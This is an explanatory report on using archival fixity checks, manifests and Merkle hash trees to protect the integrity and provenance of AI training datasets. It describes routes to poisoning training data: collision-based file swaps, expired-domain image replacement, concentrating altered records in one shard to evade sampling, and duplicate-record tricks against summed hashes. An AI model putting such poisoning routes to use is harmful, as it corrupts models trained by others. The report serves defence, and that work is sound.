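# Digital preservation fixity practices for securing the provenance of AI training datasets

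## Fixity, provenance and how training datasets are published

Archives, libraries and data centres routinely use fixity checking as part of digital preservation, the work of keeping digital files intact and usable over long periods. Staff compute a short value from each file when it arrives, store the value, and compute it again later to see whether any bit of the file has changed. AI developers train models on corpora of billions of web pages or images, which pass through several organisations and many processing steps before training. A developer who wants to show which data a model learned from, or find out whether somebody altered it, needs the kind of evidence that archivists collect, but on a larger scale.

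*Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) tested attacks that try to establish whether a given item was in a model's training data. The researchers studied Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on LAION-5B. The non-profit LAION had released that dataset in 2022 as five billion pairs of web addresses and captions, without the images, so the researchers had to download the images again. The paper reports that about 10% of the links were dead. The researchers could detect dead links, but they could not tell whether the owner of a live address had edited or replaced the picture since Stable Diffusion's developers downloaded it. They conceded that they could not guarantee that every picture they had labelled as training data was in fact training data.

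### Integrity, authenticity and quality

A digital object has fixity if its bits have not changed since a recorded moment. The object is usually a file, but *Fixity*, a chapter of the Digital Preservation Coalition's handbook for archivists, applies the idea equally to a file inside a zip archive or the records in a database. The tool for checking fixity is a hash, which archivists often call a checksum. A hash is a short value that a fixed function computes from data, and it changes when the data changes. The first hash recorded for an object is its baseline hash, and all later checks compare against it. A manifest lists the items in a dataset with a hash for each. Provenance is the record of where data came from, who held it and what they did to it.

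Archival definitions of fixity allow for deliberate change. PREMIS (2015), a data dictionary for preservation metadata, describes fixity information as a means to verify whether an object "has been altered in an undocumented or unauthorized way". When an archive converts an old file to a newer format, the hash changes, so the archive records the new hash as the baseline, along with the reason for the change. When a hash does not match its baseline, archive staff look in the provenance record for an entry that explains the change, and have reason for concern if there is none.

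Integrity means that data is unchanged. *Possibility and prevention of inappropriate data manipulation in Polar Data Journal* (2020) describes a case in which the journal's editorial office found that a dataset's hash at acceptance differed from its hash at submission. In response to a referee, the submitting author had asked the repository to withdraw the old data and register a corrected version, and the repository's administrator did not know that the data was under review. Nobody intended harm, but the journal was about to publish a paper about data that its referees had not seen.

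Authenticity means that data is what its label states. ISO's *Space Data System Practices*, the 2025 edition of the standard reference model for digital archives, treats this as a matter of degree, "judged on the basis of evidence". If someone uploads an altered copy of a well-known corpus under the original name, with a new manifest of the altered files, every hash will match even though the data is not authentic. *Caleta* (2026), which describes a system for running language models locally, makes the general point that a hash comparison is only as secure as the way the user obtained the expected hash.

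Quality means that data is fit to train on. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) recounts that LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023 after an investigator found child sexual abuse material in it. A perfect, authentic copy of the original release contains the same links to that material. A fixity check can show only that data has kept its integrity since the baseline hash was recorded. Even repeated checks cannot show whether the data was sound at that point.

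### What a hash guarantees

A cryptographic hash function takes an input of any length and returns a value of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same input always gives the same output, so two institutions can confirm that they hold identical copies of a corpus by comparing hashes short enough to fit on one line. Different files with equal hashes must exist, because there are far more possible files than 256-bit values. Equal hashes are good evidence of equal data only because nobody can feasibly find such files.

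NIST's *Hash Functions*, a page from the US standards institute, distinguishes two ways an attacker might search for inputs with the same hash. In a collision search, the attacker looks for any two different inputs with the same hash and may choose both. In a second-preimage search, one input is already fixed, and the attacker looks for a different input with the same hash. Finding a collision generally takes fewer attempts, just as two people in a room of 23 probably share a birthday, but it takes about 250 people before one of them probably shares yours.

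Finding a second preimage is much harder than finding a collision. NIST rates SHA-256 at 128 bits against collisions, which means an attack would take roughly 2¹²⁸ attempts. Its rating against second preimages is 256 − L bits, where L is the base-2 logarithm of the input's length in 512-bit blocks. A one-gibibyte file has 2²⁴ blocks, so its rating is 232 bits. Both attacks on SHA-256 are far beyond any computer. The older SHA-1 is rated below 80 bits against collisions, and NIST plans to finish retiring it by the end of 2030, but its rating against second preimages is still 160 − L bits.

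An outsider who wants to alter a dataset file after the curator has published its hash needs a second preimage, a different file with that same hash. A contributor who supplies the original file needs only a collision, meaning any two files that share a hash. The contributor can prepare harmless and harmful versions with the same hash, submit the harmless one, and swap in the other later. Collisions are easier to find than second preimages, so weak hash functions fail first against people inside the supply chain. The Digital Preservation Coalition accepts MD5, a weaker and faster function, for detecting accidental damage, and points to stronger functions where an archive must show resistance to malicious alteration.

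A hash mismatch also does not show where in a file the change lies or whether it matters. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) counts this as a main drawback of cryptographic disclosure schemes, since changing a few words in a training text gives an entirely different hash even when the meaning is the same. At the polar journal, one download link produced a different hash every time, even though the data had not changed. The office was hashing a compressed file that the repository created anew for each request and that included the current time.

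### Two ways to publish a dataset

Web-scale datasets are published as either URL-list datasets or snapshot datasets. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls these distributed and centralized datasets, respectively.

In a URL-list dataset, the publisher releases web addresses with labels or captions, and users download the content themselves. Publishers choose this form because of storage costs, privacy and copyright; the images behind LAION-5B take up several hundred terabytes. However, the publisher does not control the content at those addresses. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) notes that the owner of an address can replace or remove an image at any time, and that even the curators' first download may not match what the web archive recorded.

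DataComp CommonPool is a 2023 dataset of 12.8 billion image-text pairs. Hong and colleagues explain that its curators downloaded every image but released only a table of addresses, captions and metadata, so each user has to scrape the web again. Datasets that list other kinds of identifier also depend on content staying online, and they can lose it quickly. *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice* (2026) reports that of 8,846 street-view panorama identifiers that one project published in January 2024, 4,526 still resolved in August 2026. In *Challenges in Data Preservation for AI and ML Systems*, Tonkin and Tourte observe that every copy of a social media corpus shared as a list of message IDs differs slightly, because users keep deleting accounts or making them private.

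A snapshot dataset is a stored copy of content from a certain time. Wikipedia's regular dumps are snapshots, as are the releases of Common Crawl, a non-profit whose web crawls supply the raw material for many text corpora. Everyone who downloads a given snapshot should get the same bytes, so they can all check their copies against a single manifest. Not every publisher is free to release data this way. The maintainers of *Public Domain 12M* host their images themselves because links on the open web change, and *Public Domain 12M* (2024) states that they can do so only because they understand the images to be in the public domain.

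### From web page to training batch

A web page goes through several transformations before a model reads it, and each produces new bytes. *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026) gives counts for most of these steps in a German corpus built from 26 crawls of academic websites. The crawler had stored each page it fetched as a record in a WARC file, the usual container for web archives. The team extracted plain text from 1.88 billion such HTML captures, discarded failures and anything of 300 characters or fewer, and kept 785.8 million texts. It then hashed each text and merged the identical ones, which left 111.3 million. A tokenizer, which cuts text into the numbered units a model reads, turned these into 229.6 billion tokens.

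Other corpora are filtered much more heavily. *DataComp-LM* (2024) started with about 200 billion documents from Common Crawl and kept about 3 billion.

The last step comes at training time, when software shuffles the data and feeds it to the model in batches. *Sentry* (2025) describes a system that hashes each sample on the graphics processor as its batch loads and adds the result to a running sum. Because shuffling mixes samples from different providers in one batch, the system keeps a separate sum for each provider and can check each sum against that provider's signature.

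A hash from one stage cannot verify the next. Hashing only the source files is enough if others can repeat the later steps exactly, but often they cannot. In August 2026 Idahl and colleagues tried to rebuild a sample of their corpus from the live web. They could still download 40% of the PDF records, and more than half of those files were byte-identical to the archived ones. Yet only 36% of the identical files produced the stored text, because the neural network that reads the page images does not give the same output every time. For HTML, where 36% of records were still downloadable, 5% reproduced the stored text exactly. Verifying a tokenized corpus therefore requires hashes at every stage and a provenance record that links each stage to the one before.

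How long a hash needs to be depends on its purpose. The team's document identifiers are the first 128 bits of a SHA-256 hash. With 111 million different texts, the chance that any two share an identifier by accident is about 2 in 10²³, so the identifiers are excellent for finding duplicates. But halving the hash also reduces the work of creating a deliberate collision to about 2⁶⁴ attempts, which a well-funded attacker could manage. A curator trying to catch a dishonest contributor would want to keep all 256 bits.

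### Five ways a dataset can go wrong

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. It can happen before or after the first hash, and much damage to data involves no attacker. These problems are best classified by what a later comparison of hashes would reveal.

| Failure | What happens | Would a later hash comparison reveal it? |
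|---|---|---|
| Accidental corruption | A faulty disk or broken download damages the data | Yes, if the baseline hash predates the damage |
| Silent drift | Content changes without notice or malice under an unchanged name | Yes, if someone kept a hash of the earlier content |
| Tampering after collection | An outsider alters data that the curator has already hashed | Yes, if the outsider cannot replace the baseline hash too |
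| Substitution by an insider or compromised host | Someone with control of the storage changes the data and its recorded hash together | Only by comparison with a hash held beyond that person's reach |
| Poison present at collection | The harmful item is already there when the curator computes the first hash | No |

Accidental corruption is common in large downloads. Servers sometimes stop sending a file partway through, or return an error page instead of an image, which a script that doesn't check the response then saves as a .jpg file. *Theia* (2026) describes a downloader that guards against both by writing each image to a temporary file and renaming it only once all the bytes have arrived and passed a check. However, the downloader cannot confirm that an image is the one the dataset's publishers saw unless they supply a hash of it.

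Silent drift can affect a large share of a dataset. Carlini and colleagues downloaded LAION-400M, a smaller relative of LAION-5B, about five months after its release and found that 175 million of its roughly 400 million images had been modified. Four months later the count was 183 million. They checked a sample of the domains involved and saw nothing malicious. Nobody had saved the original bytes for an exact comparison, so their count relies on a similarity score between numerical summaries of the images. Snapshot datasets also drift when people cite them by name alone. The maintainers of *MONET* (2026), an image dataset, keep old revisions available but apply corrections and takedowns only to the latest, so two users of "MONET" may hold different data. *Hypergraphx-data* (2026), a repository of network data, makes such changes visible by giving each version its own SHA-256 hash and a changelog.

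Tampering after collection and ordinary drift produce the same hash mismatch, so a mismatch alone cannot show whether a change was malicious. A hash also detects changes only in the data it was computed from. One release of LAION-5B included hashes, but Carlini and colleagues point out that these covered the text of the URL and caption. An attacker could therefore have bought an expired domain and served different images from it without invalidating any of the hashes.

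An insider can hide tampering more easily, since anyone who can rewrite both the data and the manifest can keep them consistent. Signatures do not automatically help. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) warns that an adversary who controls the machines that issue attestations, or the training environment those attestations describe, can produce valid provenance for a poisoned run. Archives address this threat by limiting what any one person can change. At the highest of the four levels in the Digital Preservation Coalition's handbook, no one person has write access to all copies.

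Comparing hashes cannot detect poison that was already in the data at collection. If someone vandalises a Wikipedia article minutes before a scheduled dump, moderators may revert the edit almost at once, but the dump keeps the vandalised text. The dump's hash will match at every later check because the bad edit was already in the file when the curator first hashed it.

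## Baseline hashes and scheduled checks

A baseline hash can reveal only changes made to a file after the hash was computed, so archivists compute it as early as they can. They then store it safely, rehash the file on a schedule, and act on any mismatch. Much of this routine also applies to training corpora, although the damage archivists have caught with it has mostly been accidental.

### From receipt to repair

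The routine starts when a file arrives. If the sender supplied a hash, staff compute the file's hash and compare the two to see whether the file changed in transit. If no hash came with the file, staff compute one, and any damage that occurred in transit becomes part of the baseline. The *2017 Fixity Survey Report* (Barsness, Collie and colleagues, 2018) surveyed archives for the National Digital Stewardship Alliance (NDSA), a consortium of universities, government agencies, companies and non-profits. It found that archives rarely receive hashes from senders, and that the senders who do supply them are mostly digitisation firms whose contracts require it. A developer who downloads a corpus that has no published manifest also has no supplied hashes to compare against.

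*Checking Your Digital Content* (De Stefano, Fleischhauer and colleagues, 2014) lists the places where an archive can keep its hashes. A small text file stored next to the data can be passed on with it, so the next recipient can use the hashes too. A database suits the running results of scheduled checks. A hash of the whole file cannot go inside the file, because writing it there would change the file and therefore its hash. Wherever staff keep the hashes, they need a second copy elsewhere, or one failed disk could destroy both the data and the hashes.

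Staff recompute the hash whenever they move or copy the file, and also on a schedule, because data can decay on a disk even when nobody uses it. De Stefano and colleagues mention monthly, quarterly and yearly checks but don't prescribe any. *File Fixity and Digital Preservation Storage* (Bailey, 2012) reported on 24 NDSA members with a fixed schedule: 11 checked at least monthly, 5 at least quarterly and 7 once a year. Archives with more than 50 terabytes were more likely to tell Barsness and colleagues that they checked continuously, working through the whole collection and then starting again.

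Staff log every result, including the passes. If a file passed in March and failed in April, the change happened between the two checks. A developer with such a log could work out which training runs may have read the altered file.

Respondents to NDSA's 2025 survey said that when a check failed, they confirmed the error was real, looked for its cause, and replaced the file with a known good copy. Confirmation matters because some mismatches are false alarms, like those from the polar journal's download link, which gave a new hash every time. The pattern of failures can point to the cause. As De Stefano and colleagues note, a high rate of failed checks can mean the storage medium is failing. A single altered record on a healthy disk, with no log entry to explain it, is more suspicious.

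A known good copy is one whose hash still matches the baseline. Without a baseline, an archivist cannot tell which of two differing copies is right, although a majority match among several independent copies may settle it. Orbis Cascade Alliance's *File Fixity & Data Integrity*, a guide from a consortium of academic libraries, describes file systems such as ZFS, which regularly check their data and automatically overwrite damaged copies with intact ones. De Stefano and colleagues warn that an archive with such a system still needs separate hashes, because the system does not flag changes that users make through it. If someone with the right permissions edits or deletes a file, the system treats the change as correct.

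### The NDSA Levels

NDSA's *Levels of Digital Preservation* (2026) divides the routine into four levels, so that an archive can start with the simplest duties and add the rest later. These are the duties for integrity:

| Level | What the archive does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Verifies hashes that came with the content and generates them where none came; checks all content for viruses |
| 2 | Verifies hashes when moving or copying content; keeps a copy of the hashes in a separate location; reads original media through write-blockers, which prevent accidental changes |
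| 3 | Verifies hashes at fixed intervals; documents the checks and their outcomes; audits the hashes on demand |
| 4 | Verifies hashes in response to specific events; replaces or repairs corrupted content |

Orbis Cascade Alliance lists hardware failures and security breaches as examples of events that prompt integrity checks at Level 4. NDSA (2026) revised the Levels in March 2026 but did not change the integrity duties, and stressed that not every organisation needs to aim for Level 4.

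The original 2013 Levels, which Barsness and colleagues reprint, required an archive at Level 4 to ensure that no one person had write access to all copies. The current Levels lack this rule, though it would be useful for training data and the Digital Preservation Coalition's handbook still has it. Since 2019, NDSA has instead told archives to document who may write or delete content, log what those people do, and review the logs. Logs help an investigator afterwards, but the old rule could stop a single insider from altering every copy. A dataset curator worried about tampering should follow both the old rule and the current ones.

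### What archives' checks have caught

Barsness and colleagues ran the first of three NDSA surveys on fixity in 2017. The third, from 2025, came out in April 2026.

| Survey | Completed responses | Share using fixity information | Experience of failed checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 89 | 84% | Not asked |
| 2021 | 116 | Over 96% | Nearly 27% had never seen one; nearly 11% saw several a year |
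| 2025 | 89 | 94% | A quarter had never seen one |

NDSA (2021) reports that interrupted network transfers were the most common cause of failure. In the 2025 survey, corrupted bit streams and interrupted transfers were the most common errors, though NDSA describes errors overall as not very frequent.

These figures count institutions, not files, so a curator cannot derive a failure rate per terabyte from them. The respondents also volunteered, and archives that care about fixity were probably more likely to answer. The 2021 questionnaire was in English, and *Changing Practices in Fixity* (Krabbenhoeft, Kussmann and colleagues, 2021) concedes that its results cannot represent practice in much of Europe, Asia, Africa and South America.

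Even so, the surveys are decent evidence that fixity checks catch accidents in everyday work, but much weaker evidence about attackers. The 2017 questionnaire offered eight reasons for using fixity information, and although some mentioned altered data, none singled out deliberate tampering. An attacker who replaced the stored hash along with the file would not cause a failed check, so an archive that has never seen a failure cannot conclude that nobody has tampered with its files. Archives may also attract fewer attackers than training corpora do, because there is usually little to gain from altering a library's scanned photographs, while altering a popular corpus might influence every model trained on it.

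### MD5 against accidents and attackers

Archives use MD5 more than any other hash function. In 2017, 58 of 71 survey respondents used it, compared with 34 for SHA-256 and 28 for SHA-1. Mitcham (2021), who worked on the 2021 survey, reports that MD5 was still the most common, though many organisations used several functions. MD5 hashes are 128 bits long, half the length of SHA-256 hashes.

A 128-bit hash is more than long enough to detect accidental damage. A damaged file gets an effectively random new hash, which has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of matching the old one. Different files are also very unlikely to share a hash by chance. *Collision and Preimage Resistance of the Centera Content Address* (2013), an analysis of a storage system that identifies files by their hashes, estimates that an accidental MD5 match would take about 2⁶⁴ files, or 18 billion billion.

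An attacker can deliberately create two files with the same MD5 hash. *Updated Security Considerations for the MD5 Message-Digest and the HMAC-MD5 Algorithms* (Turner and Chen, 2011) cites a method that does this in ten seconds or less on a Pentium 4, a desktop processor from the early 2000s. Finding an input that matches an existing hash is still very hard, at about 2^123.4 steps for the best attack they cite. MD5 therefore still makes it hard for an outsider to replace a file undetected, but a contributor who prepares two matching versions in advance can swap one for the other. Like the Digital Preservation Coalition, Turner and Chen accept MD5 as a checksum for catching errors.

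The simplest collision attacks produce two files that differ only in meaningless data. In a more dangerous type, the attacker takes any two files and adds a little computed data to each so that their hashes match. Deng, Zhang and Shao (2023), in *Seeing Is Not Always Believing*, used this type to produce clean and poisoned versions of models and datasets with the same MD5 hash. They also made the two versions the same size, so comparing file sizes, another simple check that archives use, would not reveal the swap. A dishonest host could give the clean version to most users and the poisoned one to a chosen victim, and everyone's MD5 check would pass.

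SHA-256 defeats this attack. EIDC, a British environmental data centre, computes both MD5 and SHA-256 hashes for the data it receives. This is sensible because staff can compare the MD5 hashes with those from partners who use only MD5, and rely on SHA-256 for security. A curator who has only MD5 hashes can add SHA-256 later, but the new hashes can detect only changes made after they are computed.

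### Protecting the stored hashes

Even a strong hash function doesn't help against someone who can rewrite the stored hashes to match altered data, so where a curator keeps the hashes can matter more than which function they choose. Of the 74 archives that told Barsness and colleagues in 2017 where they kept their hashes, 32 kept them alongside the content, and some of those also kept them elsewhere. An intruder who can change the content can often change the hashes stored with it. Backing up the hash database every night helps little, because the backup will copy the forged hashes too. One archive used software that attaches tokens to its hashes and validates them to check that nobody has changed the hashes.

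A simpler measure is to keep a copy of the hashes where the people who run the storage cannot change it, such as on write-once media or with another organisation. The SHA-256 hashes of a billion records take up 32 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick, and a single root hash computed from them can be kept instead.

Another weakness of remote storage is that when a curator asks for a file's hash, the cloud provider could return the value it stored at deposit, without reading the file. Bailey credits this warning to David Rosenthal, who pointed out that cloud services had no way to prove they were not doing this. Curators can avoid the problem by reading the data and computing the hash themselves, but 10 of the 23 archives that used cloud fixity services in 2017 could not run their own checks.

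*Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) presents a protocol for checking data held on a server the client does not trust. The client asks the server for a proof about a randomly chosen set of blocks and checks the answer against a small, fixed amount of data that it has kept. Because the client chooses different blocks each time, the server cannot pass the check by replaying an old answer. The server reads only the chosen blocks, which makes frequent checks practical.

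### The cost of a full check

Checking a whole corpus requires reading every byte. At 10 gigabytes per second, one petabyte takes about 28 hours. The largest collection in the 2017 survey was 40 petabytes, which would take 46 days at that speed. Most archives hold far less. The most commonly reported size was 11 to 50 terabytes, and 50 terabytes would take less than an hour and a half. This helps explain why 55 of 74 respondents could check everything they held.

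Many systems are slower, and one respondent, who needed more than a week to check its whole repository, was considering checking less often than quarterly. De Stefano and colleagues add that checks compete with other work for processors and bandwidth, and that the extra reading wears out some media. An archive that reads all its tapes every month could soon reach the number of reads they can withstand. On disks, a curator can spread the work out. Reading one petabyte over 30 days requires only about 390 megabytes per second.

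A training team can also save work by hashing each record when its software reads it for training, much as the Sentry system does. Comparing these hashes with the baseline would reveal changes that scheduled checks can miss. Under monthly checks, for example, an attacker could alter some data just after one check, wait for a training run to read it, and restore the original before the next check, so that both checks pass.

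### What a random sample can find

A curator can also check only a sample. In Bailey's figures, 18 of 56 archives did this in 2011, but only 9 of 74 did in 2017, sampling between 1% and 50% of their content. Archives have good reason to prefer full checks, because they want to repair every damaged file and a 1% sample misses about 99% of them. A training team can usually tolerate one damaged record in a billion. It mainly needs to know whether someone has altered enough records to affect the model.

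Suppose an attacker alters m records, and the curator checks a random fraction f of all records against their baseline hashes. The sample misses each altered record with probability 1 − f, so in a large corpus the curator finds at least one with probability very close to 1 − (1 − f)^m.

Suppose an attacker has altered 250 records in a corpus of a billion, a number that matters in the data poisoning research discussed later. If the curator checks 1% of the records, the probability of finding at least one altered record is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%. With a 2% sample, it is over 99%. This probability depends heavily on the number of altered records and hardly at all on the size of the corpus. If the attacker changes only 10 records, a 1% sample finds at least one about 10% of the time. A sample that finds an altered record will probably have missed most of the others, so the curator then needs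 a full check.

This calculation assumes that the curator has a hash for every record. Curators often pack records into large files called shards, and it is simpler to hash only the shards. Suppose the billion records fill 10,000 shards, all 250 altered records are in one of them, and the curator checks 1% of the shards. The probability of finding the altered shard is 1%, even though the curator reads as much data as before. If the attacker had scattered the changes over 250 shards, the probability would again be about 92%. An attacker who knows that the curator samples whole shards will put all the changes in one. If the curator samples individually hashed records instead, the location of the changes doesn't affect the probability of finding one. However, ten million scattered records take longer to read than the same amount of data in a few large files, so checking a 1% sample of records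 takes more than 1% as long as a full check.

Repeated sampling raises the chance of detection slowly. If the curator checks a fresh random 1% of shards every week, the chance of having found the altered shard is 41% after a year and 63% after 100 weeks. Skipping shards already checked in the current cycle raises the chance to 52% after a year and makes discovery certain by week 100, provided that the change was there when the cycle began and stays in place. The order should be random and secret, since an attacker who knew which shards came next could restore them before the check. One respondent to Barsness and colleagues listed randomness among the factors in its schedule, as protection against malicious peers.

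Two years is too long to wait if developers are already training on the corpus. A curator who has only shard hashes should check every shard before a large training run. Checking a petabyte at 10 gigabytes per second would delay the run by little more than a day.

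## Manifests and hash trees for very large corpora

A curator who passes on a dataset should also pass on its hashes, in a form the recipient's software can read. Many archives use BagIt, a convention for arranging files and their hashes in a directory. BagIt's manifests are plain lists, which work well for a few thousand files. For a corpus of billions of records, a curator can instead combine the hashes into a hash tree, which lets people check a single record without downloading the whole list.

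### BagIt packages

*The BagIt File Packaging Format (V1.0)* (Kunze, Littman and colleagues, 2018) defines a bag as a directory with a "data" folder for the content and several small text files beside it. One of these, the payload manifest, lists the hash and path of each content file on its own line. The manifest's filename includes the name of the hash function, as in manifest-sha256.txt, and a bag can hold several manifests made with different functions. An archive whose old bags have only MD5 hashes can therefore add a SHA-512 manifest to each bag without repacking it.

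A bag may also have a tag manifest, which lists hashes of the payload manifest and the other descriptive files. Nothing in the bag covers the tag manifest itself, so an intruder who alters a content file can update both manifests to match. Kunze and colleagues warn that manifests protect against corruption but not active attacks, and suggest adding protections against them, such as digital signatures.

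A bag is complete if every file listed in the manifests is present and every content file appears in every payload manifest. It is valid if it is complete and every hash matches. The completeness rule is useful for training data because an attacker may prefer to add a poisoned file rather than alter an existing one, and software that only checked the listed hashes would miss the added file.

A sender can also leave some files out of a bag and list their web addresses in a file called fetch.txt. The payload manifest must still include a hash for each missing file, so the recipient can check the files after downloading them.

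### From a list to a tree

In BagIt's text format, the 32 gigabytes of SHA-256 hashes for a billion records become 64 gigabytes, before adding any file paths. Such a list is cheap to store but awkward to use for checking a single record. A researcher who has one record and a trusted hash of the corpus's manifest has to download the whole manifest to confirm that the record's line in it is genuine, because the manifest's hash depends on every line.

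A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, avoids this. For four records r₁ to r₄ and a hash function H, the curator computes:

- a hash of each record, called a leaf: h₁ = H(r₁), h₂ = H(r₂), h₃ = H(r₃), h₄ = H(r₄)
- a hash of each pair of leaves, joined end to end: h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)
- the root hash: H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

Changing r₃ changes h₃, h₃₄ and the root hash. To prove that r₃ belongs to the dataset, the curator sends the researcher an inclusion proof, which consists of the two hashes h₄ and h₁₂. The researcher hashes r₃, combines the result with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂, and compares the result with the trusted root hash.

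Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. A billion records need 30 levels, because 2³⁰ is just over a billion, so each proof has 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.14 billion pages in that month's Common Crawl, so a proof for one page would need 31 hashes. The curator still has to hash every record once to build the tree.

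Some simple versions of this design allow different datasets to have the same root hash. In the four-record example, someone could present the 64 bytes h₁ ‖ h₂ as a record. Their hash is h₁₂, so a dataset of two such meaningless "records" would have the same root hash as the real one. *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* (Ali and Cassioli, 2026) prevents this by putting "leaf:" or "node:" in front of the data before hashing it.

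Odd numbers of records cause another problem. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo et al., 2026) describes a system for valuing training data that pairs the last hash with a copy of itself on any level with an odd number of hashes. A dataset of three records then has the same root hash as a dataset of four in which the last record appears twice. With five records, an attacker could add up to three more copies of the last one without changing the root hash. Publishing the number of records with the root hash prevents this.

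### What each leaf should cover

Suppose a dataset contains labeled photographs of road signs, and each leaf is a hash of the image alone. If someone changes the label on a stop sign to "speed limit 50", the leaf and the root hash stay the same, so every check passes and the model trains on the wrong label.

Each leaf of the hash tree should cover the record's identifier, its label or caption, and its content. The identifier matters because publishers often keep labels in a separate table. If the leaves cover only labels and images, an attacker can't change a label directly, but may be able to redirect other data that refers to the record by its identifier, such as a list of images to exclude. The hashed data should also include the length of each field. Otherwise identifier "12" with label "3" produces the same bytes as identifier "1" with label "23".

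The hashes in several real designs omit part of the data. Those in LAION-5B covered the address and caption but not the image. Xu and colleagues build one tree from the text of the documents, but the root hash in their training ledger comes from a tree of document IDs only. Someone could rewrite every document under its old ID, and the ledger's root hash would still match when an auditor recomputed it. In *Sentry*, the hash of an image covers its pixel values, so as described it would not detect the altered road sign either.

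### Shards, order and text encoding

Curators also have to choose what counts as a record. The August 2026 crawl consists of 100,000 WARC files with an average of 21,400 pages each. Hashes for every file would take up only 3.2 megabytes, but a mismatch would cast doubt on every page in the file. Hashes for every page would take up 68 gigabytes, about 1% of the size of the crawl's compressed extracted text. That seems a reasonable amount of storage for being able to check any page separately.

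Whole-file hashes also stop matching when somebody repacks or recompresses the same records. Record hashes should still match, but only if the software copies each record exactly. *Combine individual downloaded warc.gz files?* (Boxman, 2024) describes merging millions of small Common Crawl files into larger ones, after which two checking tools reported that some records no longer matched their hashes. A curator can get the advantages of both file and record hashes by building a small tree from each file's records, then a larger tree from the small trees' root hashes.

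Two organisations that hash the same records in a different order will get different root hashes, so the curator needs to publish a sorting rule. Digital Corpora's *Types of Common Crawl Data used* describes a collection of PDFs sorted by their SHA-256 hashes, an order that anyone with the same files can reproduce. Sorting by identifier also lets a curator prove that a record is absent, by giving inclusion proofs for the two neighbouring records it would fall between.

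Where a file has no obvious records, software can split it into blocks. If the blocks have a fixed size, adding one byte at the start shifts the later data and changes every hash. *XET* (Denis, 2026) specifies a storage protocol that sets block boundaries by content instead. The software computes a running hash of the most recent bytes and ends a block when the hash's first 16 bits are zero, keeping blocks between 8 and 128 kibibytes. After an insertion, the boundaries soon fall at the same points in the data as before, so most blocks keep their hashes. However, the blocks don't line up with documents, and one block may contain many short texts.

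The same words can be stored as different bytes. Unicode can represent "é" as one character or as "e" followed by an accent, and Windows traditionally ends lines with two characters where Linux uses one. BagIt users have this problem with file names, because some Apple file systems re-encode them. The software then reports that a file is missing when the user can see it in the folder.

A curator could convert each text to a standard form before hashing it, but the hash can't detect anything the conversion removes. If the conversion strips invisible characters, for example, an attacker can insert them without changing the hash, even though a tokenizer may pass them on to the model. It is safer to convert the text once, store the converted version, and hash exactly the bytes the training software will read.

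### Finding the altered part

When two root hashes differ, software can compare the trees from the top and follow only the branches that differ. Finding a single changed record among a billion takes about 60 hashes. Anyone can check the reference tree against the trusted root hash, so the tree itself can come from an untrusted source.

This helps most when a team has already trained on the altered data. Ali and Cassioli give the example of a team that trains a model on a partner's dataset, and the dataset later fails its check. Downloading a correct copy fixes future training, but to decide what to do about the existing model, the team needs to know whether someone flipped two labels or thousands.

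One system builds a separate hash tree for each column of a table. Each leaf covers one cell's value, column name and row number, so the system hashes the value 42 in row 3 of the column "amount" as the text "col:amount:3:42". It then combines the columns' root hashes into a single hash and records that on a public blockchain. A team can tell from the column hashes alone whether an attacker changed the labels, the text or both.

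The system found the exact cell in all of the simple tests, as it should by design. It also took longer to build the tree, because it hashes every cell separately:

| Table size | Tree by cell | Ordinary tree by row |
|---|---|---|
| 50 rows, 3 columns | 21.8 ms | 5.3 ms |
| 50 rows, 30 columns | 194.8 ms | 6.6 ms |
| 800 rows, 10 columns | 995 ms | 98 ms |

At the speed of the last test, a table with a billion rows and ten columns would take about 14 days by cell and 34 hours by row. The tests ran browser code on files under two megabytes. A version built for speed would surely be much faster, but the tenfold difference might well remain.

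Row numbers also cause trouble when the table changes length. After the researchers inserted one row into a 20-row table, the system flagged between 12 and 16 rows in each column, because every later row had a new number. Permanent identifiers would avoid this. Ali and Cassioli concede that at their scale a signed flat list of hashes would locate simple changes just as well. The tree's advantage grows with the number of records.

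### Hashing data as it loads

Computing the hashes takes processor time as well as reading time. According to *Sentry*, an 8.6-gigabyte language model took up to 26 seconds to hash on a CPU, or about 330 megabytes per second. At that speed a petabyte would take 35 days. But the leaves of a hash tree don't depend on one another, so about 30 processor cores could keep up with storage that delivers 10 gigabytes per second. A single hash of one enormous file has to be computed in order, so it can't be split across cores.

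Sentry does this work on the graphics processor instead. The tree-based design that was fastest in most tests hashed models 11 to 269 times faster than the CPU, but with SHA-256 the speedup across all three tree-based designs ranged from 1.1 to 30 times. For datasets, Sentry keeps a running sum instead of a tree. It treats each sample's 64-byte hash as 32 16-bit numbers, adds these to the running totals, and discards any overflow. The order of the samples doesn't affect the result, so it still matches after the training software shuffles the data.

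The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 (small images) and HellaSwag (short texts). With batches of 32 samples, authentication took 13% of the time needed to load and prepare the data for CIFAR-10 and 5% for HellaSwag. On a CPU, it took 41% and 76%. Storing a hash for each sample made CIFAR-10 6.5% larger and HellaSwag 5% larger. Increasing the number of data providers from 1 to 128 added only 15% to the authentication time.

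These results suggest that hashing need not slow down training much, although the tests used a tiny dataset. The 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images total about 150 megabytes, and a petabyte is more than six million times larger. Loading the data already took up to 84% of the pipeline's time, so storage speed would probably matter more than hashing speed for a real corpus.

A sum gives weaker protection than a tree in some respects. Because each 16-bit number wraps around at 65,536, adding 65,536 identical copies of a sample leaves the total unchanged. In a corpus of a billion records, that many copies of a poisoned text would be less than 0.01% of the data. Publishing a record count or including a unique identifier in each hash would expose them. An attacker who can choose many samples might also find a combination whose hashes add up to the right total. This gets easier as the number of samples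 grows.

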